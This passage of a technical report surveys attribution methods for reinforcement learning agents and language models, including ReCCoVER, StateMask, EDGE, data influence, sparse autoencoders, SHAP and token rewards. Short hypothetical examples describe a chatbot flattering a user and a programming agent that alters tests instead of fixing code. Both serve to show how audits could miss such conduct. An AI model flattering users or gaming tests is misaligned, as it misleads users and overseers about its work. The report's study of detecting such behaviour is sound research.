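1. Find the critical states, in which the estimated value is higher than in any state that the agent could reach with one action. These are usually moments just before a large reward.
2. Train a second network that contains a separate policy for each of several sets of features, by masking the other features during training.
3. Start the environment in a critical state and force one feature to a new value, which breaks its usual connection with the others. Keep only the changes that lead to states the agent has rarely seen.
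4. Run the original policy and the alternatives for a few steps. Report causal confusion if the original does much worse than an alternative that ignores some feature.

The comparison in the last step is necessary because a change can make the task impossible. Every policy would then fail, so the original policy's failure would not show that it was flawed.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested the method on two agents that they had deliberately confused. The first drove a taxi and had learned to infer the passenger's destination from a description of the passenger. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and detected confusion in four, the taxi's four drop-off points. It detected none at the pick-up points, where the destination doesn't matter yet. The second agent copied the car in front and ignored the traffic lights. ReCCoVER detected confusion in one of two critical states, after forcing a situation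 in which the car in front ran a red light. When the researchers retrained both agents to use the features it suggested in the problem states, ReCCoVER no longer detected confusion.

These results show that the method can confirm a fault its designers already know about. Gajcin and Dusparic chose the sets of features themselves, four for the taxi task and three for the traffic task, and in each task one set avoided the fault. They also worked out by hand which parts of the environment were affected, and they call the work exploratory. Ten features would give 1,024 possible sets, and an agent that sees only pixels has no named features to mask.

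A deeper limitation is that ReCCoVER could miss the CoinRun agent's confusion. Suppose someone listed the agent's features as the positions of the coin, the wall and the hazards, and trained an alternative policy for each subset of these features on the original levels. An agent can learn to go right without knowing where the coin or the wall is, so every alternative could learn to do the same. If they did, they would all run past the coin when it was moved, and ReCCoVER would report no confusion because none of them did better than the original. Training at least one alternative on levels with the coin in different places would avoid this, but only someone who already suspected that the coin's position was the problem would think of it.

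## Can an action be traced to a reward, a moment or a past experience?

The methods so far divide credit among the features that an agent observes now. When a delivery robot turns left, its owner may have other questions. Which of its rewards made left look better? Which moves decided whether the delivery succeeded? Which experiences taught the robot to turn there? Each question divides a different number among different things:

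| Credit goes to | Explained quantity |
|---|---|
| Kinds of reward | Difference in expected return between two actions |
| Moments in an episode | The return of that episode |
| Training records | The effect of training on an action's probability or on the expected return |

### Credit that trains the agent

Training algorithms also hand out credit. If the robot completes a delivery after 20 turns, the algorithm has to choose which turns to make more likely next time. Researchers call this credit assignment. Many algorithms use an estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state:

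$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

The algorithm then makes actions with a positive estimate more likely and the others less likely. It uses the estimates to change the agent, whereas an explanation describes the agent as it is. The estimates can be very rough and still work, because many errors cancel over thousands of updates. The crudest methods give all 20 turns the same credit, including a wrong turn that the robot had to undo.

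*Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training credit with the importance of actions in a small language model learning simulated household tasks. It defines an action's importance as the success rate after that action. The correlation was 0.03 for credit based on whole episodes and 0.25 for the paper's own method, which credits individual moves. The definition probably explains part of the mismatch between credit and importance, since an action taken when the task is nearly finished has a high success rate afterwards even if it contributed nothing. Even so, credit that trains an agent well can be a poor measure of which actions mattered.

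### Splitting the reward into kinds

Reward decomposition usually starts before training. The designer writes the reward as a sum of named components, $R = \sum_c R_c$, and the agent learns a separate action value for each. Expected values add up, so for a given policy

$$Q^\pi(s, a) = \sum_c Q_c^\pi(s, a)$$

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) traces reward decomposition to a 2017 design meant to speed up learning, because each reward component usually depends on only some of the features. Juozapaitis and colleagues suggested in 2019 that reward decomposition could also explain individual actions.

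Suppose the delivery robot has rewards for fuel and safety, and has learned these values:

| Action | Fuel | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | +5 | 4 |
| Right | −3 | +6 | 3 |
| Left minus right | +2 | −1 | +1 |

The robot turns left because of fuel. On safety alone it would have turned right, but the totals of 4 and 3 don't show this. With many components, one could shorten the explanation to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here that set would be fuel alone, so the reader would not learn that the robot had given up some safety.

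If the robot always takes the action with the highest total, the table describes its choice faithfully even when the values are wrong. If the true safety value of turning left is 3, turning right is the better action, and the robot has given up three points of safety, not one. Errors can also cancel: if the robot overestimates safety by 2 and underestimates fuel by 2, its total is correct, so comparing predicted and actual total returns would not reveal either error.

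The component values must also be based on the same future behaviour. Suppose that after turning left, the robot can either recharge, which earns 2 for fuel, or wait for the traffic to clear, which earns 3 for safety, but not both. If the fuel estimate is based on recharging and the safety estimate on waiting, they add up to 5, although the robot can get at most 3.

Even correct values can be falsely reassuring, because they cover only what the designer chose to reward. If the safety reward counts only collisions, a robot that makes pedestrians jump out of its way gets a perfect safety score. Noise has no value unless the designer included a reward for it. The values also don't reveal the agent's goal. The coin was the only reward in CoinRun, so a decomposition would have credited every move to the coin, even if the agent had only learned to go right.

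In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024), neural networks learn the reward components together with their values, so a designer doesn't have to list them, but someone must then work out what each component means. Most demonstrations have been on simple problems. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) notes that earlier work used toy examples and Atari games, and extends reward decomposition to a robot arm that grasps objects and a flying robot that lands.

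One can also split the expected return by when the agent expects each reward. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) does this for Atari agents and makes a saliency map for each future step. In Breakout, the ball was prominent in the map for the reward expected 40 steps ahead but not in the map for the next step. The expected rewards are forecasts, and the game may turn out differently.

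### Finding the moments that decided an episode

After an episode, we can ask which moments decided its result. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, use only records of the agent's states, actions and rewards. They train a separate model to predict an episode's final reward $y$ from its time steps:

$$y = \sum_t w_t f_t + \text{noise}$$

Here $f_t$ is a number that summarises step $t$, taking into account related steps in the same episode and in others. The weight $w_t$ is the step's importance. In the basic version, the weights are the same for every episode. To explain a particular episode, the analyst also includes the steps in it that are closely correlated with the important ones.

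In *StateMask*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) intervene on the agent instead. They train a second network, the mask, which at each step either lets the agent act or replaces its action with a random one. The mask learns to randomise often while keeping the average return close to the original agent's. The important steps are those where it lets the agent act. In Pong, for example, random moves do little harm while the ball is travelling towards the opponent, but much more when it is about to reach the agent's paddle. Across ten games, the masked agent's average return differed from the original agent's by 5.2% on average and 15.0% at most.

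Both teams test their scores by replacing actions:

1. Take the highest-scoring steps in a recorded episode and find the longest unbroken run among them.
2. Replay the episode up to the start of that run.
3. Take random actions until the run ends, then let the agent finish the game.
4. Compare the final reward with the original one.

EDGE's fidelity score is

$$\log\frac{l}{T} - \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}$$

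where $l$ is the length of the run, $T$ the length of the episode, $d$ the change in reward and $d_{\max}$ the largest possible change. A low score is good. If ten random actions in a 200-step game turn a win into a loss, the score is log 0.05, or about −3.0. If it takes 40 actions, the score is −1.6.

In the games that Cheng and colleagues report, StateMask did better on this kind of test than EDGE and two methods based on value estimates. When they randomised 10% of the steps in Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 84.9 percentage points if StateMask chose the steps and by 63.0 if EDGE did. This is good evidence that StateMask finds moments when random actions do harm, but the test is not fully independent because the mask also learned by randomising actions in the same games. In a separate survey, which measured plausibility rather than faithfulness, they asked 41 people which explanation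 best matched their intuition, and 71% chose StateMask for an agent that played nearly perfectly.

### Failures with no decisive moment

The mask can miss important steps when their effects on the return cancel out, a limitation Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the agent makes a brilliant move at step 10 and a blunder at step 50. If randomising the first loses 5 points and randomising the second gains 5, randomising both leaves the return unchanged, so the mask could mark both steps as unimportant.

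EDGE can have a different problem, because the steps that best predict a result may not have caused it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent lost because it was out of position. If so, the mistake came earlier, and the agent may already have been too late to reach the ball by the highlighted steps.

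Gradual failures are even harder to trace. Suppose the delivery robot sets out with 50 units of spare charge and wastes one unit on each of 60 moves, so its battery runs out before it arrives. Correcting any ten moves would save the delivery, but correcting fewer would not, so no single move was decisive. If we replace a run of moves with random ones that waste at least as much charge, the robot still fails, so this test would not identify any run as important. Shapley values would divide the gain from correcting all 60 moves equally, giving each move 1/60 of it. That describes the failure fairly but doesn't help us find a moment to repair.

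A developer who repairs the highlighted moment may wrongly assume that the rest of the agent's behaviour is sound. Cheng and colleagues retrained agents from the steps that StateMask had identified, and the agents' win rates rose by at most 2.4 percentage points in the four games shown in the main results. The agents may have had little room to improve, so these gains are weak evidence of how often the highlighted moments were the real fault. *RICE* (2024) also uses StateMask to guide further training. This produces a new agent, and the old scores don't necessarily apply to it.

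Two other approaches trace events further back. *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024) uses the known rules of the environment and can explain conditions other than the final reward. For the robot, one might ask which moves left it with too little charge for the trip. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a causal model, repeated for every time step, to follow the effects of earlier states and actions. This could capture a slow build-up, provided the causal relations stay the same throughout the episode.

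### Tracing behaviour to training records

As in the loan example at the start of this report, we could measure a training record's influence by removing it and retraining. With millions of records, researchers usually estimate the effect from gradients instead:

$$\text{influence of record } z \approx \nabla f(\theta) \cdot \Delta\theta_z$$

Here $f$ is the quantity to explain, $\theta$ is the list of the model's parameters, and $\Delta\theta_z$ is the change that record $z$ made to them. If a record moved two parameters by 0.1 and −0.2, and $f$ has slopes of 3 and 1 in those parameters, the record's influence is 3 × 0.1 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.1.

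In online reinforcement learning, the agent collects experience as it trains, so each record changes the policy and, through it, the records collected later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to define the effect of removing a record. One replays the later records unchanged, and the other lets the altered agent collect new ones. The paper proves that the two effects can have opposite signs, even for a learner that makes only two choices between two slot machines.

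The following numbers show how this can happen. Suppose both machines pay out on the second try, and the learner adjusts more after a choice that was unlikely. An early record has raised its probability of trying the better machine from 50% to 70%. The table gives its final probability of choosing that machine:

| | If it tries the better machine | If it tries the other one | Average over its own choices |
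|---|---|---|---|
| With the early record | 93% | 10% | 68% |
| Without it | 95% | 15% | 55% |

Whichever machine the learner tried, replaying the same second try without the early record gives a higher final probability, so the record looks harmful. But without it the learner would have tried the better machine less often, and the average would have fallen from 68% to 55%. The record was therefore helpful. (Rege's informal explanation is different. He describes a reward of zero that steers the learner to the better machine, but under the update rule in his paper a reward of zero changes nothing.)

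Rege also proves that replays alone cannot settle the question in general, however many we run. For the slot machines, the gap between the two answers becomes small if the learner takes small enough steps and never becomes nearly certain of its choice.

### What the 2025 and 2026 experiments found

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by explaining one training round at a time. They study proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that alternates between collecting a batch of experience and making limited changes to the policy. The batch is fixed within a round, so they can estimate how each record in it affects the probability of an action or an approximate measure of return.

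In a driving simulation, they followed an agent as it learned to slow down behind another car. Early on, the most influential records were those where slowing down had a positive advantage estimate or another action had a negative one, largely regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records came from similar traffic situations. In a simple grid game, they compared the advantage estimates with averages over many simulated continuations. The estimates in the most harmful records tended to be far off, often with the wrong sign.

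Across six environments, removing harmful records in every round let agents match ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. Hu and colleagues tried several removal rates and reported the best, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. Their measure of return also uses the same advantage estimates as training, so if many records share an error, a harmful record can look helpful. They argue that the combined signal is fairly robust, but acknowledge that their scores can't be clearly interpreted as showing what would have happened without a record.

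In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) follow a record's effect through later rounds. Their estimator calculates how removing the record would change each later update, and can include the resulting change in the experience collected. In a lunar landing game, they found records that looked harmful within their own round but helped in the long run. Scores based on a single round also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

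They checked the estimates by removing groups of records, retraining over two rounds with new experience, and measuring the actual effect. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects for two simulated walking robots:

| Scores | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn, the method that Hu and colleagues adapted | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, later updates only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
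| RL-IF, including changes in experience | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF is clearly better than TracIn, but a correlation of about 0.2 is far too weak to identify with confidence the record behind a particular action. Including changes in experience made almost no difference, but these changes had little time to accumulate over two rounds. Liu and colleagues say it is still unknown when they become important.

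They also used the scores to filter training data over windows of up to five rounds. Across six tasks, agents needed on average 42.8% less new experience to match ordinary training, although the extra computation slowed training on two of them. Scores can evidently help choose data even when they are weak explanations, because a filter only has to remove more harmful records than helpful ones.

Scoring records by removing them one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose a driving agent learned to run red lights from 100 nearly identical records. Removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each would score near zero, and an auditor might conclude that none of them caused the behavior. A better test would be to remove all 100, retrain the agent with freshly collected experience, and check whether it still runs red lights.

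## What does attribution mean for a language model trained in all three ways?

A current chatbot goes through all three kinds of learning in turn. It first learns to predict unlabelled text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For a text of $N$ tokens, training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. At 0.9, it adds only 0.11. The second stage applies the same formula to example answers, so it is supervised learning. In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives rewards for them. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model's probabilities are the policy.

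The reward may come from checking the final answer, as in mathematics, or from a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a score. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe how developers usually build one. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the network learns scores that fit their choices:

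$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1 therefore mean a 73% chance that a person would prefer the first answer.

### One question, three explained quantities

Suppose someone shows the chatbot a short story, adds "I worked on this for a year", and asks whether it is any good. The answer begins with "Wonderful". "Why did it say this?" could mean at least three things:

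| Question | Explained quantity | Credit goes to |
|---|---|---|
| What in the prompt led to "Wonderful"? | The score of that token | Tokens of the prompt |
| What inside the model led to it? | The same score | Internal features |
| Why does the chatbot flatter people? | The rise in flattery during reinforcement | Parts of the reward |

The score in the first two rows is usually the logit, the raw number that the model turns into a probability. If deleting the remark about the year of work lowers the logit of "Wonderful" by 2 and leaves that of "Decent" unchanged, the odds of "Wonderful" against "Decent" fall by a factor of about 7. From this we can tell that the remark mattered, but not whether the model treated it as a sign of a good story or of an author who wants praise. That is a question about the model's internal workings. A habit of flattery is a property of the policy, so we can't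 explain it from a single answer.

### Finding features inside the model

Inside the model, each token has an embedding of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite such an embedding $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

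Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and $z$ lists how active each one is. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible while a penalty, or a fixed limit on the number of active directions, keeps most of $z$ at zero. For example, suppose $h$ is (3, 4) and the directions include (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding 3 times the first and 4 times the second gives $h$, but 5 times the third gives the same result with only one direction. Researchers, or another language model, then read the texts that activate a direction most strongly and give it a name such as "praise". These directions are also called features, but here we call them internal features to distinguish them from the model's inputs.

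As with disentangled embeddings, unlabelled data alone cannot identify the right directions. Retraining the autoencoder from different random starting values tests how far limiting the number of active directions solves this problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs. The proportion depends on the number of features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match in another run when the autoencoder had 512 features, 87.0% when it had 4,096, and 54.5% when it had 32,768.

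In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, a small, old language model, to see which features recur. They counted two features as the same if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing some of the recurring features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many of the unstable ones, which tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the embedding space in every run, so the runs apparently differed in the axes they used for that region.

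More training didn't remove the unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8%. An older design with a penalty instead of a fixed limit had almost none (0.3%), but it captured 83% of the variance in the embeddings, compared with 89% for the main design at about the same sparsity.

### Trained autoencoders and random ones

A feature that recurs could still be useless, so researchers also compare autoencoders with simpler alternatives. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first made artificial embeddings from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Four kinds of autoencoder each captured about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all common, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

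Tests on real language models compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed random or nearly so. The best of these partly random versions scored 0.87 for how well a language model could describe its features, against 0.90 for full training. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept from one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact about a city without disturbing others.

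These near-ties are weaker evidence against autoencoders than they seem, because the best baseline was only partly random. Training could move each direction until its cosine with its starting point fell to 0.8, which allows a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction. In 2,304 dimensions, that leaves a lot of room to learn. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to 0.57–0.62, and in one design the variance captured fell from 85% to 58%. Concept detection hardly got worse, probably because some of 73,728 random directions will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests, not as a rejection of autoencoders.

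The descriptions are the weakest evidence. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that autoencoders trained on language models with random parameters can get description scores similar to those from a trained model. Recurrence does distinguish trained models from random ones, since the share of stable features fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues randomised GPT-2's parameters.

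Results on practical tasks are mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trained classifiers on internal features for 113 datasets, but improved versions of ordinary methods did just as well. It also cites successes in other work, such as using internal features to remove a bias from a classifier and to find undesirable features that a preference model had learned.

### Does SHAP predict what steering does?

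The activation of an internal feature shows that the feature is present, but not how much it affects the output. As with attention weights, a large activation can have no effect, because the effect also depends on how much each unit of activation adds to the logit. For a feature in an early layer, this amount is not fixed, because the rest of the network lies between the feature and the logit. Researchers can estimate it with an attribution method or measure it by steering, which means changing the feature's activation and running the rest of the model.

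Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared the two in October 2026:

1. Run sentences from film reviews through GPT-2, and use an autoencoder to turn the last token's embedding at layer 7 into 32,768 internal features.
2. Train two probes, small classifiers that predict from these features whether the review is positive. One is linear and the other is a neural network with 32 hidden units.
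3. Keep the 116 features that have a non-zero weight in the linear probe and are active in at least 5% of sentences.
4. Score the features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients, and the gradient times the difference from the baseline, then average each feature's scores over 2,000 sentences.
5. Raise each feature's activation at the last token, and measure how much GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" changes relative to "awful".

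They then calculated two rank correlations. The first, importance, compares the absolute values of the scores and the effects, and the second, direction, compares their signed values.

| Probe and score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear: plain weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Network: SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Network: Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
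| Network: gradient times difference | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Asterisks mark results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The first row covers three methods because they are identical for a linear model. SHAP gives a moderate indication of which features matter, though a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in rank. It does not indicate the direction of each feature's effect, but the plain weights do.

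I think the averaging explains most of the failure on direction. In the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is

$$w_j \times (\text{mean activation in the 2{,}000 sentences} - \text{mean activation in the baseline sentences})$$

The baseline was 100 sentences drawn at random from the same collection, so the difference in brackets is close to zero and its sign depends on which sentences were drawn. A feature with a weight of 0.5 and means of 0.30 and 0.33 gets a score of −0.015, as if it counted against a positive review, but another 100 baseline sentences could make the score positive. The age feature at the start of this report had the same problem, because its effects on individual applicants averaged out to zero. The plain weight keeps its sign because it isn't multiplied by this difference.

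Scores for individual sentences avoid the problem, and they predicted direction better than the averages, though still weakly. Among the features active in a sentence, the scores' correlation with the effect of removing each feature was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the network.

The moderate result on importance is also uncertain. Xie and Al-Moubayed pushed each feature in proportion to its usual activation, so strongly activating features got bigger pushes. Such features also tend to get larger average SHAP scores, which could produce some of the correlation. The scores also explain the probe rather than GPT-2, the model being steered. A feature can help the probe recognise a positive review without affecting GPT-2's choice between "wonderful" and "awful", so even a perfect account of the probe could fail this test.

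The study shows that agreement between methods is poor evidence of faithfulness. In the network, the three methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than they did with the effects of steering.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to neutral sentences, and deleted the only emotional word from others. SHAP ranked changed features above unchanged ones 79% of the time after an insertion, but only 52% of the time after a deletion, which is close to chance. They conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence, as the watermark experiments also suggested. But the new clause always came at the end of the sentence, where they computed the scores, so its position may account for part of the difference. All of these results come from one small model, one layer and one task.

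### Which words earn the reward?

The simplest training methods give every token of an answer the same credit, as with the delivery robot's 20 turns. In an example from *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), only the selected column of a database query is wrong, but training rewards the whole query, including the wrong column, because the query does well on other criteria.

Attribution offers a way to divide the reward more finely. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses scores of the LIME and SHAP type to split a reward model's output among tokens, and *Grad2Reward* (2026) does it with gradients from a language model that acts as a judge. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a reward model that scores each step of a mathematical solution. A token's influence $I_i$ is the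 drop in the step's score $R$ when a neutral token replaces it, which they estimate as the gradient times the difference between the two tokens' embeddings. They then give each token the reward

$$R + 0.5\,R\,\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}$$

Suppose a step has a score of 1 and three tokens with influences of 3, −1 and 0. Their rewards are 1.375, 1.125 and 1. The second token lowered the score, but its reward is larger than that of the third, which had no effect. If the calculation kept the signs of the influences, the second token's reward would be 0.875.

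For one 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 48.0% with a reward for the final answer only, 50.6% with step scores added, and 53.8% with the token rewards. Keeping the direction of each token's influence lowered the last figure to 52.6%. Discarding direction therefore improved training even though it makes the scores a worse description of the reward model, so here too credit that trains well need not be a faithful explanation. The choice of baseline also affected accuracy, which was 50.3% when Wu and colleagues used the marker that ends a chatbot's turn as the neutral token, slightly below the 50.6% without token rewards. They suggest that this marker signals a finished answer, which affects the reward model's score.

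Christian and colleagues avoided choosing a baseline by scoring every token in the vocabularies of ten reward models as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer, so an attribution for one reward model is weak evidence about another. The models tended to overrate common tokens, and they gave very low scores to some references to identity groups. These scores completely describe each model's behaviour on that prompt for one-token answers, but a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers.

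Other researchers look inside the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an autoencoder into it, so that each score traces to a few internal features. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses internal features to detect unstable preferences and correct them without retraining.

None of these methods shows that a reward caused a habit. Suppose the chatbot writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and the four correct ones each get an advantage of +1 and the other four −1. If three of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones open with "Great question!", the phrase gets a net credit of +2. The reward depends only on the final number, so an attribution of the reward would give the phrase no credit. Over many problems such accidents should cancel out, unless the phrase tends to accompany a style of answer that is more often correct.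 The chatbot may also have learned the habit before reinforcement, from the example answers. To find out whether the reward caused it, one would count how often the chatbot uses the phrase before and after reinforcement, then repeat the training with a changed reward.

### Building attribution into training

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs, 2026) argues that explanations of finished models are unreliable because the models were not trained to support them. It proposes two conditions for a faithful attribution. Agreement means that the scores predict the effects of specified interventions to within a stated error. Validity means that training prepared the model for those interventions, so that its response is not an extrapolation to unfamiliar inputs.

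Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. It learns by filling in hidden tokens, so a hidden token is a familiar input and can serve as a valid baseline. Near its output, the model passes information through about 33,000 named concepts, which a separate program had labelled in the training text. The logit of a token $y$ is then a plain sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the part of the logit that no concept accounts for. If "praise" contributes 3, "fiction" contributes 1 and $\rho(y)$ is 1, removing "praise" lowers the logit from 5 to exactly 2.

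This is an advantage over an autoencoder added afterwards, because the model computes its output from the concepts. But Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept named "sports" could also carry information about gender, which would make its name misleading even if its score were exact. An input token's score measures the effect of hiding that token alone, so the scores can still be misleading about the effect of hiding two tokens together, as occlusion was for an applicant with both a job and collateral. The model can also retrieve training texts similar to its output, but Madsen and colleagues don't claim that those texts caused the output.

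Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts on performance. The company's series of smaller models, trained with and without concepts over a thousandfold range of computation, is a better test. The concepts reduced performance slightly, the reduction did not grow with scale, and the measures of interpretability improved. Guide Labs produced all of these results and defined the measures itself, so the results still need independent checking.

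Madsen and colleagues are somewhat unfair to the alternative. They write that random autoencoders match trained ones at causal editing, but Korznikov and colleagues found this only for the baseline whose directions were partly trainable.

### An accurate account of one word

Even an exact attribution for each token can give false reassurance about the policy. The probability of a whole answer is a product over its tokens:

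$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each token depends on the ones the model has already written. In the feedback on the short story, the user's remark about the year of work may strongly affect the word "Wonderful" but have little direct effect on later tokens. When the chatbot praises the ending a hundred tokens later, a faithful attribution gives most of the credit to "Wonderful". Someone who checked only that sentence would conclude that the remark had no influence on it. But without the remark, the answer might have begun with "Decent" and gone on to criticise the ending.

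This difficulty remains even with Steerling-8B's exact sum. Removing "praise" changes the current logit by the predicted amount, but if the model then picks a different token, everything after it can change, and the sum for the original token doesn't predict how. To find out whether the remark produces flattery, one has to generate many complete answers with and without it and compare how often they are flattering.

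The gap is wider when a language model works as an agent. Suppose a programming agent takes 100 steps on each task and has a 1% chance at each step of altering a test instead of fixing the program. It will alter at least one test in about 63% of tasks. An auditor who reads faithful explanations of 20 randomly chosen steps has an 82% chance of seeing none of these alterations. All 20 explanations could be correct but describe only ordinary steps, such as opening a file because its name appeared in an error message. The auditor would learn more by running the agent on whole tasks and checking whether the tests had changed.
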